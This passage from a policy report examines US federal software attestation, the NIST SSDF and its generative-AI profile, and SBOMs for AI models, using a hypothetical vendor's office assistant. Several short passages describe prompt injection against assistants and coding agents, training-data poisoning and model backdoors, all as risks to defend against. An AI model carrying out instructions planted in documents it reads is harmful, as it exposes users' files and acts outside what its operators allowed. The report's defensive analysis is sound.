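The final objection concerns customers outside government. Most software that agencies buy is also sold to private businesses, so Leiserson argued that federal pressure had protected everyone who used it. Voluntary efforts have also moved further from government. The leaders of CISA's Secure by Design campaign, which had encouraged companies to take on more of the work of keeping their products secure, left the agency early in Trump's second term. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reported in November that two of them, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, were continuing the work independently. They had helped persuade hundreds of companies to sign a pledge to build safer products, which has some value, but a supplier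 that ignores the pledge doesn't lose a federal sale.

### Did the requirement work?

Vought called the old process "unproven", and nobody has published evidence that it worked or that it failed. Critics described paperwork and inconsistent requests, and defenders described the form's purpose, but neither side produced figures on flaws or break-ins at companies that had signed it.

Biden's remark about suppliers that left known flaws unfixed is the closest thing to evidence of failure, but he did not name the companies or say how many there were. Those suppliers could also have attested honestly, because the form did not require a company to fix every flaw.

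The administration withdrew the requirement partly because it was unproven, but there had been little time to test it. Agencies began collecting forms for critical software around June 2024, about 19 months before Vought ended the policy. Even with more time, comparing companies that signed with those that didn't would have been misleading, because companies that sign readily are likely to be the careful ones. A fair test would need to track whether the same companies changed their practices after signing. CISA's sample checks would have supplied some of that information, but the administration cancelled them in June 2025 and so lost its best means of finding out whether attestation worked.

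### Agency practice since January 2026

It is unclear whether any agency still requires the form. OMB did not ask agencies to publish their choices, so a supplier has to check each solicitation and ask the contracting officer. Shortly after the withdrawal, Cybersecurity Dive expected some agencies to keep the form and others to write their own questions, which might be more or less demanding. It also noted that a White House review of how agencies certify technology for use could eventually produce new government-wide standards. Schwartz thought it was too early to say whether the security of agencies' software would change, and expected much to depend on the agencies with the largest software contracts.

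At least one large department, the Department of Defense, still uses the SSDF, which it adopted in a guidebook on software development. Lipner praised the department for this and urged other agencies to rely on the SSDF when they request attestations instead of starting from scratch. Friedman also considered it a solid tool, but warned that NIST had not designed it for compliance or measurement. Attestations are also appearing in narrower rules, such as GSA's AI clause, which calls for them from subcontractors.

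Vought's memo went to agencies and did not change their existing contracts. If an agency had already put the attestation form into its contract with the example vendor, the vendor would still have to comply until the two sides amended the contract. Vought also did not say what happens to forms that companies have already signed, which include a promise to report any lapse in their practices. A cautious company would keep reporting lapses until its customer told it in writing to stop.

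### The revision of the SSDF

NIST released its draft of *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) on 17 December 2025, about two weeks after Trump's deadline, and accepted comments until 30 January 2026, a week after Vought's memo. According to slides from NIST, the new practice on continuous improvement (PO.6) has three tasks and the one on updates (PS.4) has four. Under PS.4, a company should test updates, deliver them responsibly, and preferably let customers control when they take effect.

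The example vendor would struggle to meet this last preference. When it changes its assistant, all users get the new version at once, so the agency can't stay on the old one unless the vendor runs a separate copy. This is only a preference in the draft, so the vendor could still follow the rest of the practice by testing each change before release.

Trump's order gave NIST 120 days to finalize the draft, which meant mid-April 2026. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* web page still listed version 1.1 as final when NIST updated it on 13 April, and it is unclear whether NIST has finished version 1.2 since.

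The companion guidance is further along. In September 2026 NIST opened its *DevSecOps Practices* (2026) for comment until 9 November. The guide, which it is preparing with Google, Microsoft, IBM and other companies, shows ways to carry out SSDF tasks with real products. It starts with closed-source software developed in the cloud. Its summary does not specify a version of the SSDF.

Under Biden's plan, the new practices would have gone into the attestation form once NIST finished them. Now nobody has to add them, and an agency that chooses to use the form will ask suppliers about practices NIST published in 2022.

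## Does the attestation reach model weights and training pipelines?

M-22-18 does not mention AI models, their weights or their training data, so the example vendor would have had to decide for itself whether the attestation form covered the model in its assistant or only the web application around it. The question still matters where an agency chooses to use the form or has already written it into a contract.

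### Is a model software?

Young's broad definition of software covers everything from firmware to cloud services, including products that contain software. It comes from NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022), which adds that software counts whether it runs on the customer's premises or in the cloud. M-22-18 also applied to outside software that affects an agency's information without running on the agency's own systems. The assistant as a whole was in scope because it is a cloud application that reads agency documents. The definition does not settle whether the form's statements also cover the model artifacts inside the assistant.

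The attestation arguably covers model weights because the vendor attests to a product, and the product doesn't work without its weights. The same goes for an adapter and for the system prompt, the instructions that the vendor places before every user's request. Some model file formats can also carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Training datasets are harder to include because the vendor never delivers them, but customers rarely receive source code either, and the form still covers its protection.

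One argument against coverage is that CISA's form refers to "source code supply chains" and "internal code", whereas weights are numbers that no programmer wrote. Similarly, a company attesting to a navigation app would hardly think it was vouching for how surveyors drew the map. The Department of Transportation's purchasing rules, in *1239.101-72 Definitions*, support this reading by defining software as a set of instructions or programs that tell a computer to do specific tasks. Under that definition, the assistant's system prompt would probably qualify as software because it is literally a set of instructions, but the weights might not, even though they have far more influence on what the assistant does.

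The form also covers third-party components. Young's 2023 amendment defined a component as a software object that packages some functionality, has a clearly defined interface and "conforms to a prescribed behavior". A file of weights packages functionality, and the program that loads it requires a fixed format. It's much less clear that the file conforms to a prescribed behavior, because developers train a model and then test it to find out how it behaves.

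The closest thing to an official answer is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a NIST companion to the SSDF also known as SP 800-218A, but it contains evidence for both sides. Task PS.1.1 of the SSDF, which CISA tied to the attestation form, is to restrict access to all forms of code. Booth and colleagues recommend that secure code storage under PS.1.1 include models, weights and training pipelines, which suggests that the existing task can cover them. However, they also wrote separate tasks for protecting training data and weights, and marked both as absent from version 1.1 of the SSDF, on which the form is based. NIST would have had little reason to add these tasks if the old ones had plainly covered weights.

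Officials knew about the gap before they finished the form. In January 2024, *NIST sees opportunity to update secure software attestation common form* (Friedman, 2024) reported that NIST's Kevin Stine had told a workshop that work on the planned AI guidance could eventually lead to changes in the SSDF for purchasing purposes. CISA released the final form that March without a statement on models or training data.

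No official text settles whether the attestation covers the model. Including it better fits the rule's purpose, since Young wanted assurance about the products agencies use, but the form's wording favors leaving it out. An executive who signed with only the application code in mind would have had a reasonable argument for doing so. An agency that wanted the model covered therefore needed to say so, and CISA's November 2023 draft let agencies add their own requirements in an addendum to the form.

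M-22-18 does not require an attestation for an open-weight model that an agency downloads itself, whether the model counts as software or data. Software that anyone can obtain free of charge is exempt, and the memo does not cover data.

### The example vendor's pipeline

Suppose the vendor first collects typical office questions to base its training examples on. If it keeps them on the machines where it develops the assistant, the form covers their storage, because the vendor attests to controlling and monitoring access to those machines. The form doesn't clearly cover the questions themselves. Unless a dataset counts as a component, none of the four statements covers where the questions came from or whether anyone altered them before the vendor got them, so the vendor could truthfully sign even if it had copied every question from an anonymous website.

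The labelling contractor's workers then write answers and rank them. On the broad reading, which treats the model as part of the software, they are helping to develop that software, so the vendor would have to secure their work environment. It can do that if they log in to a labelling tool the vendor runs, where it can require multi-factor authentication and record who wrote what. If the contractor sends finished spreadsheets from its own office, the vendor has no direct knowledge of the machines involved and shouldn't attest to their security without assurances from the contractor. On the narrow reading, the spreadsheets are data, so the attestation doesn't cover the contractor's office. On either reading, nobody would ask the contractor for its own attestation, since it doesn't produce the software the agency uses.

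The company that released the open-weight model had already pretrained it. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive part of the pipeline, and it gives the model most of its abilities. That company signs no attestation, because Young exempted the makers of third-party components. The vendor's signature doesn't cover that company's training machines either, since the final form's note to signers refers to code the producer developed.

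On the broad reading, the vendor must still make a good-faith effort to check the model file it downloaded and manage known vulnerabilities, and it must keep a record of the file's provenance "to the greatest extent feasible". It could record the developer's name, the download address, the date and a cryptographic hash, but not the training data or code, which the developer hasn't published. The qualifier would let the vendor sign truthfully, but the agency would learn nothing about the data behind most of the assistant's behaviour. Only the developer could attest to pretraining from its own knowledge, and it would have reason to do so only if it itself sold a product to an agency.

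Fine-tuning is the stage that most resembles building ordinary software, because a computer combines the base weights with the training examples to produce a file that the vendor will release. If the form covers the model, all six minimum actions for secure environments apply to the training machines, including separation from other systems and monitoring for intruders. The vendor rents these machines, so it can attest to its own accounts and settings but has to rely on the data-centre operator for the hardware and the staff with access to it. If the form covers only code, the vendor could leave the training machines out of its attestation, provided it doesn't build the application on them.

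Fine-tuning also makes it harder to separate the vendor's own work from a third party's. Young treated a component as third-party only if another organisation developed it. If the vendor trains an adapter, the original weights remain a separate third-party file and the adapter is the vendor's own. If the vendor adjusts all the weights, it produces a new file that two companies developed. The distinction matters little for the provenance statement, which covers both internal code and third-party components. It matters more for the statement on secure environments, because a vendor that calls the whole file its own implicitly vouches for pretraining too.

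Before release, the vendor evaluates the assistant. The form requires the vendor to check for security vulnerabilities before each update, using automated tools or comparable processes. A vendor could satisfy this requirement by scanning its open-source packages and application code, without ever prompting the model. An evaluation that measured only how well the assistant summarises documents would not help much either. A relevant test would check, for example, whether hidden text in a document can make the assistant reveal another user's files.

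That weakness can count as a vulnerability even though no line of code is wrong. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) includes weaknesses that come from incorrect trust assumptions, and an assistant that obeys text in any document it reads has such a weakness. The vendor's chief executive could sign truthfully for whatever tests the company runs, but an agency can't tell from the form whether those tests included the model.

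The form covers how a company develops and builds software, so the servers that answer users' requests fall mostly outside it. The vendor must still operate its vulnerability disclosure programme and deal with the reports it receives. But if an intruder replaced the weights on a production server after release, every statement about how the vendor had developed the assistant could remain true. The security of running services falls mainly under FedRAMP and the agency's own contract terms.

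### The SSDF profile for generative AI

President Biden ordered SP 800-218A in Executive Order 14110, his 2023 order on AI, and NIST released it on 26 July 2024. It is a "community profile", a version of the SSDF adapted to a particular use. SP 800-218A keeps the 42 tasks in SSDF version 1.1, with a few reworded, and adds six. It gives each task a priority and attaches recommendations, which a company should follow, and considerations, which it should think about.

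| Added task | What it involves | Priority | What the example vendor might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Monitor how software behaves in development environments | High | Raise an alert when a training machine sends files to an unfamiliar address |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and changes | High | Log every edit to the labelling contractor's examples |
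| PS.1.3 | Protect weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and changes | High | Require two people to approve any change to the released weights |
| PW.3.1 | Analyse data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use | High | Search the examples for phrases that recur suspiciously often |
| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and document which data have no known origin | Medium | Record the base model's training data as unknown |
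| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data | Medium | Add requests written to trick the assistant |

Here, "aligning" data means examples that teach a model to behave as its developer intends, such as the contractor's ranked answers. Poisoning means planting harmful examples in the training data.

Booth and colleagues recommend that people and programs reach model weights only indirectly, for instance through a service that runs the model without handing over the file. They suggest that companies consider preventing all human access to the weights, and they list encryption, digital signatures and machines with no network connection as possible extra protections. They advise monitoring confidentiality only for closed models. The example vendor would therefore only need to monitor its public base model for changes, though it might want to keep its own adapter secret.

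Much of the testing advice falls under tasks that already existed. Under PW.4.4, a company should verify the integrity and provenance of any model it acquires, then scan and thoroughly test it before use. Under PW.7.2, it should scan every model for malware and backdoors. Booth and colleagues list red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as one method a company could use under PW.8.1. They don't explain how to find a backdoor in a model's billions of weights. The profile covers what a company should do, and NIST was only considering adding examples of how to do it.

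Booth and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary methods of recording versions and history suit the source code for a model's architecture better than its final weights, which exist only after training and fine-tuning. It's hard to record everything that went into those weights. Booth and colleagues recommend that companies apply secure practices as far as they can and document the parts that those practices don't cover. The attestation form would have been more informative if it had followed the same rule. The example vendor could have written that it secured its fine-tuning machines but knew nothing about pretraining, and the agency could have decided how much that mattered.

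The profile addresses three groups: companies that develop models, companies that build software on top of them, and organisations that acquire the result. The example vendor belongs mainly to the second group, but its fine-tuning also counts as model development. The profile suggests that the customer agree with the other parties on who is responsible for each task and how each will attest to it. This would work well where an agency, a vendor and a model developer all have contracts with one another. But the agreement can't bind the company that released the example vendor's base model, because that company has no contract with the vendor or the agency.

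The profile is voluntary. It leaves out the deployment and operation of AI systems and most data governance, so an agency couldn't rely on it to cover the assistant's production servers.

SP 800-218A was probably always voluntary, even though M-22-18 was still in force when it was published. The memo required agencies to comply with the SSDF "and any subsequent updates", which could be read to include the profile, but NIST describes the profile as a supplement to SSDF version 1.1, which it left unchanged. Suppliers also attested only to the practices itemised on the form, so CISA would have had to revise the form before anyone had to attest to anything about training data.

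Vought's 2026 memo refers agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices". It's unclear whether Vought meant to include the profile, SP 800-218A, which is a separate publication despite the letter A in its number. This makes little practical difference because everything on the memo's list is optional.

NIST doesn't appear to have revised the profile. Its project page still listed the profile as final in April 2026, even though Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The SSDF 1.2 draft revises the general framework, and neither of its two new practices is specific to AI. Once NIST finishes version 1.2, the profile will refer to an outdated edition until someone updates the cross-references.

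On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks against AI, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The profile relies on an earlier edition of the taxonomy for its list of threats, so a future revision of the profile would probably draw on the new one.

### A model that changes without a version number

Suppose the example vendor replaces its base model but keeps the assistant's name, web address and application code. Staff would get different answers to the same questions, but there would be no jump from version 2.5 to 3.0, which Young used as a test. The assistant would still be in scope because the vendor developed it after September 2022.

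The test matters more for an older service, such as a 2020 document search tool to which a company later adds a language model. Young's 2023 amendment covers hosted services that deploy "continuous updates", and new weights are plausibly an update. CISA's November 2023 draft instead referred to software "to whose code" the producer delivers continuous changes, so a company that replaced only the weights could say it hadn't changed the code.

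The vendor may have signed its attestation long before that weekend. NIST's 2022 guidance favoured statements about a company's continuing processes over statements about one release, because software changes often. According to JD Supra's *CISA Releases Proposed Security Attestation Form for Software Producers*, CISA at first expected companies to submit a new form for any major software change and asked how often that might happen. Under the final form, an existing signature covers later versions until the company reports a lapse. A company-wide attestation needn't name a product, and the Department of Transportation told companies filing one to leave product names and version numbers out of the file name. An agency might therefore be unable to tell from its records which model the vendor was using when it signed.

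This arrangement makes sense for ordinary software, because a careful process that produced a sound version last month will probably produce another this month. The inference is weaker for a model, because the vendor can run the same training steps on a different base model and get an assistant with different weaknesses. Booth and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a company retrains a model or adds new data sources. The form's requirement to check before each update would have a similar effect if the weights count as part of the software. If they don't, the vendor can swap the model without testing it and still comply with its attestation.

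The vendor can also change the assistant by editing the system prompt, which takes seconds and needs no training. The form covers this kind of change better. PS.1.1 includes "configuration-as-code", meaning settings stored and managed like source code, and a system prompt in the vendor's repository fits that description well. The vendor would then have a record of who changed the prompt and when.

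A vendor that hosts its own copy of the model at least decides when the weights change. Many vendors instead send requests to a model that another company runs. If that provider can update the model without notice, the vendor can't truthfully attest that it checks every update before release. The vendor could use a fixed version if the provider offers one, or tell the agency that its checks cover only its own application.

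The preference in the SSDF 1.2 draft for letting customers control updates would help a little. NIST's slides apply that preference to "the software package and application configurations". Booth and colleagues describe weights as configuration parameters, so the preference could reasonably extend to a change of model.

### Code written by AI agents

Coding agents may write much of the example vendor's application code. A coding agent is a program built on a language model that takes a task, edits files, runs tests and submits the result. Booth and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code, because they assume that a company should evaluate all code before using it.

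That is a reasonable way to treat flaws, since a flaw is equally dangerous whoever introduced it. But the form also covers who has access to the code, how the company checks it and where it came from, and people and agents differ more in these respects.

Multi-factor authentication is a good example. A developer can tap a physical key to prove who is logging in, but an agent typically uses a digital token or works inside a session that a developer has already opened. A vendor can enforce multi-factor authentication for every person and still have most of its changes come from accounts that don't use it. Build servers have long used automated accounts too, but a build server repeats a fixed job, while an agent chooses its next step based partly on text it has just read. If an attacker plants instructions in that text, the agent may carry them out with whatever permissions it has.

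The form addresses this risk better than one might expect. The vendor must log and audit the permissions that link accounts and machines in its development environments, including an agent's permissions. It must also document software that creates undue risk there and limit its use, which could apply to the agent itself. A vendor that gives each agent its own account with narrow permissions could sign both statements comfortably. If agents use their developers' accounts, the logs will attribute the agents' actions to the developers, and an audit will be much less useful.

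The requirements for review are weaker. The SSDF distinguishes code review, in which a person reads the code, from code analysis, in which tools look for problems with or without a person's help. Task PW.7.2 accepts either, and the form requires only "automated tools or comparable processes". A vendor could therefore have one agent write a change and another check it, and truthfully sign the form even if no employee had read the result. This may work well for common mistakes, but it's riskier if both agents run on the same model, because they may overlook the same flaw.

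SP 800-218A suggests that companies consider human approval for security checks above a certain level of risk. It also suggests making sure that no model is in the critical path of significant security decisions without a person involved. Approving code for release to a federal agency is arguably such a decision. Both suggestions are considerations, the weaker of the profile's two kinds of advice, and neither appears on the attestation form.

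An agent that writes code on the vendor's instructions is a tool, so under Young's test the code is most naturally the vendor's own, even if another company trained the model behind the agent. The vendor must therefore record the code's provenance, including how it originated and changed. Since the SSDF doesn't require naming everyone behind a change, a minimal record might name only the developer who started the agent. A useful record would also identify the agent, the model version and the person who approved the change, so that the vendor could find the code a model had written if that model later turned out to have a serious defect.

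Agents also choose open-source packages, sometimes without being asked. The form treats those packages like any others, so the vendor has to check them and keep records of their origin. The vendor can meet that duty by configuring its build process to reject any package that isn't on an approved list, whether a person or an agent tried to add it. Human review is harder to enforce, because a tired employee may approve hundreds of agent-written changes without reading them. An agency that wants a person to have understood the code should ask how many changes each reviewer approves in a day.

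## What does a software bill of materials record, and what would one say about a model?

An agency could know how the example vendor develops its assistant without knowing which packages the assistant contains or who trained the underlying model. It could ask for an SBOM, and M-26-05 lets it require the vendor by contract to supply a current one on request. How much the agency learned would depend on which fields the vendor filled in. CISA and its partner agencies recommend a minimum set of fields for all software, and the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies recommend a longer set for AI.

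### The minimum fields

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published the first American list of minimum elements in July 2021. CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced it on 29 July 2026. Their version has 17 data fields, ten of them new.

| What the fields describe | Fields kept from 2021, some under new names | Fields added in 2026 |
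|---|---|---|
| The SBOM itself | Author, timestamp | Author's signature, format name, format version, generation context, tool name, tool version, SBOM version |
| Each component | Producer, name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | Hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

For an open-source package in its assistant, the example vendor would record the producer, name, version and at least one identifier that a computer can look up in a vulnerability database. It would also record which other component depends on the package, a hash that identifies the exact file, and the licence under which the vendor may use it.

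The "producer" field replaces the 2021 field "supplier name", which had caused confusion about distributors. CISA now wants the name of the organisation that created the package, even if the vendor downloaded it from a registry run by someone else. If there is no clear producer, the vendor should say that the provenance is unknown.

Most of the new fields concern the SBOM document. "Generation context" records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build. An SBOM made from source code shows what the developers told the build system to include, while one made from the finished program shows what a scanning tool could recognise in it. The two lists can differ considerably, so a buyer needs to know which kind it has received.

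CISA identifies two widely used formats: SPDX, proposed by the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, proposed by the security organisation OWASP. A supplier may choose either, and CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used format that computers can process.

### Indirect dependencies, unknown fields and non-code files

The 2021 list called only for top-level dependencies, the packages that a developer chooses directly. CISA now asks for every component, including the packages that those packages depend on, at every level. It wants buyers to be able to rule out a newly reported flaw when the SBOM doesn't list the flawed component, which is only safe if the SBOM is complete.

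An SBOM author who leaves a field empty should now say whether the information is unknown or withheld. The example vendor may not know who maintains a small package, and it may choose not to disclose which product filters its users' requests. CISA says the author should have a process for answering questions about withheld security-related information. A buyer may treat the SBOM as incomplete if essential data are withheld.

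The author may leave out non-code files, although it may include those that matter for security, such as configuration files. If weights count as data rather than code, the example vendor could omit them and still meet the minimum, even though they determine its assistant's behavior more than any other component. The hash field may not cover weights either, because CISA defines it for an "executable component artifact", and a file of weights arguably isn't executable.

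CISA probably didn't intend that result. It lists AI systems as possible components, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes a 2023 CISA statement that SBOMs should capture AI models and their dependencies, including data. But CISA added no fields for AI to the 2026 list. It only mentioned that buyers might find extra information useful, such as the contents of a model card, where a developer describes a model's purpose, training and limits.

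CISA also says that how often a hosted service should deliver an SBOM may need further specification. It wants a new SBOM for each version or update, which could mean one every day for the example vendor. It acknowledges that so many documents might overwhelm both sides, and suggests that a supplier could offer snapshots through a programming interface instead.

CISA states that the minimum elements create no new requirements, but an agency can use their wording in a contract.

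### The G7 list for AI

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (2026) fills much of the gap. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters, which a supplier would provide in addition to an ordinary SBOM. Experts from the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, including CISA, worked on the list with the European Commission between August 2025 and February 2026. France's agency, ANSSI, announced it on 13 May in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) and expects it to be adapted as the technology changes.

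| Cluster | Number of elements | What the supplier records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the SBOM, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The system's parts, how data move between them, and what happens to users' input |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin and contents |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware bill of materials if one exists |
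| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The system-level cluster would cover some questions an agency is likely to have anyway. The example vendor would say whether it uses agency staff's requests to improve its model, and whether the assistant sends text to outside services such as web search. In the security cluster, the vendor would list controls such as encryption and filters against malicious prompts, which is again close to self-attestation.

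Several elements in the G7 list's models cluster match ordinary SBOM fields, including name, version, identifier, licence and hash. For the hash, the group gives the example of a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so a supplier that follows the list can't leave out the weights on the ground that they aren't code.

CISA wants one organisation listed as the producer of each component, while the G7 group allows several and suggests naming the companies involved in pretraining and fine-tuning. The G7 approach suits a vendor that has adjusted all the weights of someone else's model.

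The model's description should include its lineage. The supplier records the earlier model it fine-tuned to make the current one, or the model whose outputs it used as training data, a technique called distillation. It also records known derivatives. An agency that wanted to avoid a particular developer's models would check the lineage first, because a product's brand name may not reveal whose weights it contains.

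The remaining, more technical model elements include the architecture, the number of parameters, the amount of text the model can take in at once and the type of tokenizer. "Training properties" covers the techniques used in pretraining and afterwards, such as learning from people's rankings of answers. The group also asks for known weaknesses and limitations.

The datasets cluster covers data used at any point in the model's life, including for evaluation. Its provenance element is the most demanding on the list. The supplier records who contributed the data, how it collected them (for example, by copying websites or through a commercial agreement), how it cleaned and labelled them, and how any synthetic data were generated. Other elements record a hash of the dataset file, any dataset it derives from, and whether it contains personal, copyrighted or national-security data. The attestation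 form has no equivalent entries.

For several elements, including training properties, the group suggests linking to existing documentation. This saves work, but if a developer rewrites its model card after the vendor has signed the SBOM, the signature will still be valid because the web address hasn't changed. A careful vendor would save a copy of the page and record its hash.

The list also has no separate element for an adapter or a system prompt, although a vendor could enter both as system components. The group considered adding an element for how much a system may decide on its own, but left it out. It noted that different jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. The element would have helped a buyer judge how much damage a compromised agent could do.

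The G7 elements are voluntary, and the group says they create no requirements, standards or legislation. It also says an SBOM for AI can't secure a supply chain unless buyers connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

The file formats have been improving their coverage of AI models. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that, as of October 2025, CycloneDX 1.6 had no explicit fields for adapters, tokenizer fingerprints or quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory). *TAIBOM* (2025) criticized the format because it could list a dataset but not express its role in training. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* now gives an example for version 1.7 in which a model's entry names its ancestor and points to a separate entry for its training data. SPDX also has an AI profile, which requires exactly one licence conclusion for every AI package.

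### An SBOM for the example vendor

If the vendor trained an adapter and left the base model's weights unchanged, a shortened SBOM for AI might contain the entries below. The hash values are invented, and a real SBOM would have a separate entry for each package.

| Component | Producer | Hash (SHA-256) | Origin and training | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | The vendor | 7be0… | The vendor's own code | Proprietary |
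| Open-source package | Unknown | c413… | Public registry, version 4.2 | MIT |
| Base model | The model's developer | 9c1e… | Earlier models in its lineage: unknown. Training: link to the developer's model card | Developer's public licence |
| Pretraining data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adapter | The vendor | 51ad… | Fine-tuned on the office examples, for use with the base model | Proprietary |
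| Office examples | The vendor and its labelling contractor | e802… | Questions from the vendor, answers from the contractor's workers. Use of other AI models: unknown | Proprietary |
| System prompt | The vendor | 30f7… | Text withheld | Proprietary |
| Server hardware | Unknown | Not applicable | No hardware bill of materials | Not applicable |

In simplified CycloneDX, the entry for the adapter would look like this:

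```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "Example Vendor",
  "name": "office-adapter",
  "version": "14",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51ad..."}],
  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{"name": "base-model"}]},
  "modelCard": {"modelParameters":
    {"datasets": [{"ref": "office-examples"}]}}
}
```

If researchers found a backdoor in the base model, an agency could search its SBOMs and learn within minutes that the assistant uses that model. If the agency heard that hackers had broken into the labelling contractor, it could see from the SBOM that the contractor's work went into the adapter but not into the base weights.

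The vendor can't complete the entry for pretraining data, but the agency at least learns that the vendor doesn't know what the base model was trained on. The vendor could find out more about the office examples. Workers might have submitted answers from another company's chatbot as their own, and the vendor could ask the contractor whether it allows this and how it checks.

### What a matching hash proves

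With a hash function such as SHA-256, changing one weight among billions produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the vendor hashes the base model on its server and the result matches the hash in the SBOM, it has the same file, bit for bit. The vendor could easily detect any change an intruder made to the weights after the SBOM was created, as long as the intruder couldn't also alter the SBOM.

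A matching hash doesn't show that the model behaves safely. If someone planted harmful examples in the pretraining data, the developer would hash the resulting weights in good faith, and every copy would match. The same weights can also behave quite differently with another adapter or system prompt, which is a good reason to hash those as well.

The hashes also don't prove that the vendor trained the adapter on the office examples listed. The vendor might have trained on last month's version of the data and hashed this month's by mistake. Signed provenance, in which the training system records its own inputs and outputs as it runs, is an attempt to provide that proof.

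A hash mismatch can have a harmless cause. Quantizing the weights changes the hash, and so does saving them in another file format, even if the numbers stay the same. Mismatches can occur even for ordinary files. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, found that two SBOM tools gave different hashes for what should have been the same licence file in one project. The researchers attributed this to inconsistent file naming and a lack of instructions for reproducing the values.

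The example vendor's customer, an agency, never holds the weights, so it can't compute their hash. It has to trust the vendor's word that the model on the server matches the one in the SBOM. An agency that ran the model on its own machines could check this itself.

### How accurate are SBOM tools?

Independent tests don't support CISA's claim that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". CISA gave this as its reason for dropping the old advice to tolerate mistakes, and it justified its longer list partly by progress in the software that generates SBOMs.

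Wang and colleagues ran six tools on 3,287 public software projects in October 2024 and repeated this a year later with newer versions, producing 55,444 SBOMs in all. They compared the packages that each pair of tools listed for the same project. In the first round, average agreement was 7.84% for projects in C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. A year later it was slightly lower for all three, though the change was not statistically significant.

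Those averages make most of the tools look somewhat worse than they are, because one of the six, ScanCode, agreed with almost nothing the others found. The best pair agreed on 64% of packages in Java projects. On average, a tool's 2025 version agreed with its 2024 version on only about half the packages, so an agency comparing two SBOMs might mistake a tool update for a change in the product.

Two tools can agree and both be wrong, so Wang and colleagues also checked 100 Python projects by hand and identified 660 packages. GitHub's tool did best, finding 58.5% of the packages in the 36 projects for which it produced a usable SBOM. Four others found between 12% and 43%, and ScanCode found none. No tool got more than 20% of the licences right.

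To find the reasons behind such differences, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every package a project installs.

| Tool | JavaScript packages found | Rust packages found | JavaScript entries with a hash | JavaScript entries with a licence |
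|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | 98.2% | 75.8% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | 0% | 60.2% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | 0% | 0% |

Syft and Trivy score low on JavaScript mostly because, by design, they tend to leave out packages that developers use only for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the running program needs and none of the 4,930 that only the developers need. An agency looking for flaws in a running product might prefer the shorter list, but attackers also target build tools. The standards don't specify which packages belong in an SBOM. Without a lockfile, both tools produced an empty SBOM.

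None of the three tools filled in the supplier. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) found the same omission in GitHub's SBOMs for 10,000 popular projects, and none of those SBOMs fully met the 2021 minimum. A supplier field that is filled in may still be wrong. Microsoft's tool named a supplier for 62% of Python packages in Wang and colleagues' tests, but its accuracy for suppliers was below 10% in the projects they checked by hand.

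Manually installed software is even harder to find. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 Docker images, which are packaged programs ready to run on a server. About half contained at least one manually installed package, and prominent tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

Most of these researchers scanned public projects from the outside. The example vendor controls its own build, so it can do better, particularly if it keeps lockfiles and records what it installs by hand. Still, an agency shouldn't treat a missing entry as proof that a component is absent unless it knows which tool the vendor used and what that tool leaves out.

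### How well do developers document their models?

For a model, the main problem is that much of the information isn't public. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The researchers used an OWASP tool that generates an SBOM for AI from each model's public page and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

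Even those middling scores are inflated, because every SBOM got full marks for the fields that make it a valid file. The average for model-card information was only 19.51%.

| Information in the generated SBOM | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

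Nearly every SBOM had something in the description field, but only 211 descriptions went beyond placeholder text. An agency whose contract required only that the field be filled in would have accepted almost all of these SBOMs.

The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe, since intended use is a standard heading in model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected which fields appeared. Their figures show what a buyer would get from an automated SBOM better than they show what developers have written on the page.

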